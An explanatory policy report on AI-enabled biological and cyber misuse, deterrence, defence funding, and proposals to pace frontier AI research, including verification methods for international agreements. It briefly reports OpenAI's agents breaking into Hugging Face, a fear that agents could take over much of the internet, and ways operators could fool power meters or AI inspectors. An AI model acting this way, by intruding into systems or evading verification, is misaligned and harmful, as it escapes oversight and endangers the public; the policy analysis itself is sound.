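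A lone attacker with little training depends on other people for almost everything, so a refusal from an AI model or a DNA supplier may be enough to end the project. A state has its own scientists, laboratories and suppliers, so refusals hardly affect it. But a state is easier to deter because it has much to lose. It may hold back because it fears retaliation or expects the attack to achieve little.

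Deterring an attack by threatening retaliation requires knowing who was responsible. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want a permanent national ability to determine whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate, based partly on FELIX, a US intelligence research programme that looks for signs of genetic engineering. Good defences can also deter attacks by making them less likely to succeed. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, calls for a layered system before AI-enabled weapons become "undeniably advanced", and Axios reports that the RAND study, which Guerra led, treats public health preparedness as a deterrent.

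The most difficult case may be a rich group that wants mass death for its own sake. It could buy much of what a lone attacker lacks, and the threat of retaliation or the prospect of a limited effect might not deter it. Aum Shinrikyo had a trained virologist and still failed, so money and expertise don't guarantee success. But if such a group did succeed, a country would depend on its respirators, clean air and medicines.

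The RAND study focuses on preventing a release, so it covers less about limiting the harm afterward. It also covers only events at least about ten times as large as the COVID-19 pandemic, so its priorities may not suit smaller attacks. One of its suggestions, that AI companies and DNA suppliers share warning signs, would help against attacks of either size. An AI company might dismiss a strange question and a DNA supplier a strange order, but pooling the two might reveal a pattern. Sharing would need strict rules, or a graduate student with an unusual project could end up under investigation.

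Several of the nine defences would be weaker if the US acted alone, and the hardest would take more than four years to build.

### Who pays, and who gets protected?

The most serious objection is that governments rarely pay for such defences until after a disaster. The Belfer Center points out that the world was unprepared for a coronavirus pandemic in 2020 despite plenty of warning. A minister who buys respirators that expire unused looks wasteful, and nobody notices an epidemic that good ventilation prevented. Software has the same problem. According to IFP, Alpha-Omega, a well-regarded programme for securing open-source code, had received funding only in the low millions, although single flaws have caused billions of dollars in damage.

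Multi-year funding would help sustain defences, as would choosing ones that people use every day. Voters may be more willing to defend a system that tracks flu and cleans the air in schools than a warehouse full of masks. Funding could still fall short, which is a problem for anyone who, like Narayanan and Kapoor, would rather rely on resilience than restrict AI, because the public would then have neither resilience nor restrictions to protect it.

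Rich countries may also protect themselves first, as they did when they bought most of the early COVID-19 vaccines. According to the Gates Foundation, many clinics in poorer countries rely on tests that look for common pathogens and can miss new ones. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *CZI Funds New Cohort of Researchers* (2020) announced $2 million in grants to help scientists, many of them in low- and middle-income countries, find new pathogens by sequencing. IFP's plan for the CDC alone would cost 40 times as much.

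Software repairs spread more fairly because anyone can download a corrected open-source program, although a clinic with an unsupported machine may be unable to use it. Rich countries have a selfish reason to share the means of detecting outbreaks. An outbreak that starts in an unmonitored place may have spread a long way before it reaches an American airport, so a sequencing laboratory in a large city without one might give the US more warning than swabs at a twenty-first airport.

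## Should governments prepare to slow automated research?

Governments have good reason to prepare to slow automated AI research, but the case for slowing it now is weaker, at least if the aim is to prevent the misuse of science. Governments have no reliable way to check whether a foreign rival has slowed down too, and few people are working on one. Most proposals for a slowdown also aim mainly to keep AI under human control. They would delay some new dangerous capabilities but do little about the ones that anyone can already download.

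### What the employees asked for

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development, or of automated AI research in particular.

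The signers included Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list saved that day, shows that 267 of the first 1,134 signers were anonymous. The total later reached 1,324, according to the blogger Simon Willison. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

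The signers of the "Pacing the Frontier" statement ask for the option to slow down rather than an immediate pause, which probably made the statement easier to sign. It doesn't specify how fast is too fast, who would decide, or what companies should do with the extra time, and it doesn't commit the signers' employers to anything. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added a comment that AI companies should start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. The statement doesn't mention biology or cyberattacks, but New Jersey congressman Gottheimer (2026), in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, endorsed it while calling for mandatory biosecurity rules.

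The signers turned to government because no company wants to slow down first. Suppose two AI companies would both prefer to spend three months on safety work before training their next models. If only one does, it loses customers to the other, so each is tempted to start training right away, whatever its rival does. A law can solve this problem within one country, but no court can enforce an agreement between the US and China.

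### Turning pacing into a rule

Fist and colleagues at IFP consider "pacing" too vague to be a policy. In their version, experts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, it would have incentives to move computing power and staff away from that research. It could use those resources to work on safety research or society's defences, serve more customers, or build new applications.

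For example, suppose automated research began to increase AI's hacking ability every week by as much as Mythos Preview did. The company responsible might move half its research chips to finding and repairing software flaws until defenders caught up. AI could still improve much faster than it does today, because the rule would apply only to the most dangerous acceleration. Better defences would also let governments set the threshold higher.

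Choosing the thresholds is the hard part. Fist and colleagues offer a few as illustrations rather than proposals, including a set rate of improvement in AI models, a set amount of harm from models that act against their developers' intentions, and the use of AI to design and make an effective biological weapon for less than a certain sum. Nobody could safely test for the biological threshold, and if it were crossed, the warning would come too late. Earlier signs, like the hazardous capabilities in RAND's if-then framework for biological tools, would be more useful.

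Fist and colleagues don't think current evidence justifies a slowdown. But they want CAISI to write guidelines that include plans for moving staff and chips without ruining the companies, so that nobody has to devise those plans during an emergency.

### How could rivals check on each other?

A government could enforce a slowdown at home with existing technology, because it can inspect its own companies and punish violations. An international agreement is harder to enforce, since each country could gain an advantage by secretly breaking it. Fist and colleagues think that a reliable agreement today would probably require large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres, in which case the slowdown would amount to a pause.

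Better technology might allow narrower agreements. Most proposals concentrate on computing power, because frontier AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips, which are easier to observe than ideas. IFP describes four methods:

| Method | How it would work | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Power metering | Meters record a data centre's electricity use. Training usually draws more power, with large peaks when many chips work together, than running a finished model | The operator could disguise its work or tamper with the meters |
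| Secure chips | Chips produce trustworthy records of how their owner uses them, without revealing trade secrets | Existing chips can do this only in a limited way |
| Re-running samples | Checkers automatically repeat a small share of a data centre's work and compare the results with what the operator declared | It misses data centres that nobody has declared |
| Trusted AI inspectors | An AI system that both sides trust examines secret records, reports only whether the operator broke the agreement, and then erases its memory | The operator could try to trick the inspector |

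Re-running samples works like a tax audit. Suppose a developer disguises 100 forbidden jobs as permitted ones, and the checkers re-run 2 per cent of all jobs at random. The chance that they pick at least one forbidden job is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Intelligence agencies would have to rely on satellite images, heat sensors, informants and records of chip sales to find undeclared data centres. If countries wanted an agreement soon, these agencies would probably have to do most of the checking, because none of the four methods is mature. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification of AI, and most of the promising ideas have no working prototype yet.

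IFP wants CAISI and industry to lead a consortium that would build prototypes, share test hardware and eventually construct a data centre whose work outsiders could verify. It also suggests a contest in which teams make mock agreements and win prizes for breaking them undetected. A good test cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars, which is very little compared with what companies spend on AI. One precedent is Project Vela, a US research programme for checking Soviet compliance with the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests.

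Some promises may be impossible to check even with excellent tools. A power meter might distinguish training from ordinary use, but it can't show whether the training is making a model safer or better at hacking. IFP acknowledges that nobody may ever be able to verify compliance with a rule that allowed certain kinds of training only for safety. The first agreements would probably have to set a cruder limit, such as a cap on the total amount of training.

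### Anthropic's two essays

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time. Amodei changed position because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet, and thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

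Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has since done. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The second step needs government help partly because competing companies would face legal difficulties with some of the coordination.

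Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) turned this into an outline for legislation. Besides the mandatory testing Amodei already wanted, the legislation would require risk assessments and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block a company from releasing a dangerous model or using it internally. It would also impose a "waiting period" of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve future ones.

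Anthropic said it would try a 14-day wait voluntarily. It also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. In June, Anthropic had said it would support one if well-resourced companies in several countries stopped under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). The two positions are compatible if Amodei thinks nobody will meet those conditions, but the emphasis has changed.

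### Those who would go further, and those who wouldn't

The AI Futures Project, whose forecasts are among the earliest, wants much stronger measures. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out four options that the US could impose on its own companies:

- A temporary pause on improving frontier models. Companies could, for example, have to use all their computing power to serve customers.
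- Minimum shares of computing power for customers (perhaps 70 per cent) and for safety research (perhaps 25 per cent), with nearly all the safety work published.
- A rule that companies may use a model for AI research only if they finished training it some months earlier, perhaps nine.
- A maximum level of risk, judged by independent assessors.

The second option would leave about 5 per cent of a company's computing power for everything else, including new models. That would be a drastic change, since IFP reports that leading companies now use more computing power to develop models than to serve customers. The fourth option is the group's ideal, but it would depend on numbers that nobody knows how to measure. The group's example is a limit of 1 per cent existential risk a month. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would create a total risk of about 11 per cent, which few people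 would consider safe.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomed the waiting period but considered it too short. The group's model predicts that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept the rule throughout a period of rapid progress. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because research can continue in the meantime, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

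These figures come from a model with very uncertain inputs, but they are useful for comparing the measures. Amodei calls the same six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay can erase much of a company's commercial lead and still make little difference to when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible, use the pause to convince China that the US is serious, and negotiate a slowdown lasting many years.

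The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go further. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed the bill. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress.

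Some campaigners have gone to court instead. On November 12, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. A lawsuit doesn't have to wait for Congress, but a judge would have to decide which models to stop and when development could resume. Laws written for ordinary business disputes would give the judge little technical help.

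Britain has proposed a much gentler approach, in which countries would agree that people must always keep control of AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. It could make later agreements easier, but principles alone wouldn't slow research. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles before a dedicated British AI law, so British companies may not face binding rules for some time.

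The Trump administration prefers to press ahead. On September 29, it persuaded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to sign a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as deliberately light-touch. It calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, but the companies would police themselves. Anthropic's Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start".

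### Buying time with export controls

If the US had a longer lead over China, American companies could slow down without falling behind. Fist and colleagues estimate that the US has about ten times as much AI computing power as China and a lead of about eight months. Tighter controls on chips and the machines that make them could increase the computing advantage to well over a hundredfold, which would add several months to the lead. They also cite an industry estimate that the US could gain about seven more months by stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. In the best case, the lead might exceed two years.

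Current chip export controls have large gaps. Chinese companies can buy some powerful American chips legally, smuggle others and rent more in third countries. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips accessed through a cloud service in Thailand. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei supports three related bills. The MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking machines, the AI OVERWATCH Act would write limits on advanced chip exports into law, and the Chip Security Act would require ways to check where chips are.

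The estimate of a two-year lead is optimistic. The eight-month figure comes from CAISI's test of one Chinese model in May, and later measurements with other models and methods mostly found shorter gaps. Computing power also becomes less important over time. IFP reports that training may be getting at least ten times more efficient each year. If so, a developer with a tenth of the computing power could match a given model within about a year, and one with a hundredth within about two.

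A lead over China also wouldn't help an American company whose closest rival is another American company. Each would still fear the others, and might use a larger lead to move faster instead of working on safety. Export controls therefore give companies more time for safety work only if something else, such as a law, makes them use the time that way.

China's reaction is hard to predict. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks how China would respond if the US gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. It might put more money into its own chips, try harder to steal American models, or refuse any agreement that kept it in second place. IFP expects foreign adversaries to make theft a priority if an American company fully automates AI research. But an American lead would also give China a reason to negotiate, particularly if the US offered to relax some controls in return. Amodei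 wants to keep the controls while pursuing cooperation, which gives China less to gain.

Some cooperation has already happened. Chinese and American companies signed the same voluntary safety commitments in Seoul in 2024, and in September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. These measures are modest, but a hotline could help with misuse as well as accidents. If a model in either country helped someone make a pathogen, both governments would want to know quickly.

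### What would slowing down cost?

Slowing AI could delay cures. Amodei, who believes AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, mentions a father who died of an illness that researchers learned to cure a few years later. By one estimate, a set of achievable medical technologies would save about 3.6 million lives a year. If slower AI delayed all of them by two months, about 600,000 people would die who might have lived.

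That calculation assumes that a lack of better frontier models is delaying these technologies. Many still need trials, factories or money instead, and existing models can already help with much of the work. IFP's version of pacing would also move chips and staff towards applications such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. The loss of medical benefits is therefore a strong objection to a general pause lasting years, but a weak one to a 90-day wait before a company uses a new model for AI research.

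A slowdown might also help less cautious rivals, as Leavy argues in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026). Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from or steal. This is probably true while China is behind. But if the US paused for longer than its lead, the best models might come from Chinese companies that publish their weights, and the risk of misuse could be greater than if the US had not paused.

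Others worry about the power of the companies proposing the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, and doubts that the industry should police itself. Anthropic called for a conditional pause in June, days after it confidentially filed to go public. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that sceptics saw such warnings as business strategy. When Anthropic announced its training delay in November, its shares rose 15.9 per cent in a day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading proves little, but investors evidently didn't expect the delay to seriously harm the company.

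A waiting period would restrict the leading companies most, since it would apply only to models much more capable than earlier ones. Smaller companies could use the time to catch up. But they would find it harder to afford assessments and auditors, and an agreement among large companies to limit progress could easily become a cartel. A public body should therefore set the limits. Doing nothing could also concentrate power, as IFP notes, because a company that automated its research might keep far better models for itself than it sold.

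Broad rules could also restrict ordinary AI. Reason argues that the Sanders bill would do this, and even the narrower ban that Casar wants would need a careful definition. Amodei notes that companies have for years used AI to filter training data and make their chips run more efficiently. A ban on any use of AI to improve AI would cover that work, although few people consider it dangerous. Rules based on measured capabilities or waiting times would be narrower, but companies could try to evade them, for example by describing a major new model as several small improvements.

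### How much would pacing reduce misuse?

The proposals differ greatly in how much they would reduce the dangers in biology, chemistry, cryptography and software. The last column of this table gives a rough judgement of each.

| Proposal | Main aim | Effect on misuse of science |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | The ability to slow down later | None until someone uses the tools |
| IFP's thresholds | Severe risks from automated AI research | Potentially large, if they cover biology and hacking and staff move to defence |
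| Amodei's testing rules | Loss of control and misuse | Direct, but only for models under US control |
| Amodei's waiting period | Runaway AI research | Small and indirect |
| AI Futures pause | Loss of control | Delays new capabilities, but leaves existing ones |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Superintelligence | Uncertain, because it depends on which systems the ban covers |
| Public Citizen lawsuit | A halt at five companies | Delays their new models if it succeeds, but not those of other developers |
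| Manchester Compact | Human control | Small at first, though shared warnings could help |
| Export controls | A longer US lead | Could give defenders more time before Chinese open-weight models catch up |

Under the waiting period, a company that finished an unusually good virology model could sell access to it on the first day if the model passed its safety tests. The company would only have to wait before using the model to build a better one. This makes sense if the main fear is AI that improves itself too quickly, but someone who wanted to use the model to make a pathogen wouldn't have to wait.

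Delay helps defenders, but a short delay helps mostly with quick work such as repairing software. Two months would cover less than a tenth of the time needed to build IFP's sequencing system for detecting new pathogens. Any delay helps only if someone funds the defences in the meantime.

Pacing the development of AI wouldn't limit what people do with existing models, either. Mythos Preview had already found the flaw in HAWK when the employees published their statement, and others may find more flaws with the same generation of models. IFP's second and third uses for the freed resources, wider adoption and new applications, could slightly increase misuse by making existing capabilities cheaper. The AI Futures Project's rule that companies should publish their safety work would need exceptions for biology, where a published test of a safeguard might reveal how to get around it.

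Some tools for pacing could be more useful against misuse than pacing itself. IFP suggests that companies could prove to one another that they had not trained a model on particularly dangerous virology data, without revealing the rest of their training data. A cautious company could then filter its data without wondering whether its rivals were gaining an advantage. Such proofs would be worth having even if automated AI research were much less dangerous than people fear.

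Governments could also slow particular kinds of research instead of AI as a whole. The NSA reportedly tried this with cryptography, and biologists have agreed not to make mirror bacteria. A similar rule for AI could delay the public release of a model that showed a large new ability in biology or hacking, while vetted defenders used it to prepare. Making the June executive order's voluntary 30-day access period compulsory and extending it to biology would do more to prevent misuse than a longer ban on using the model for AI research.
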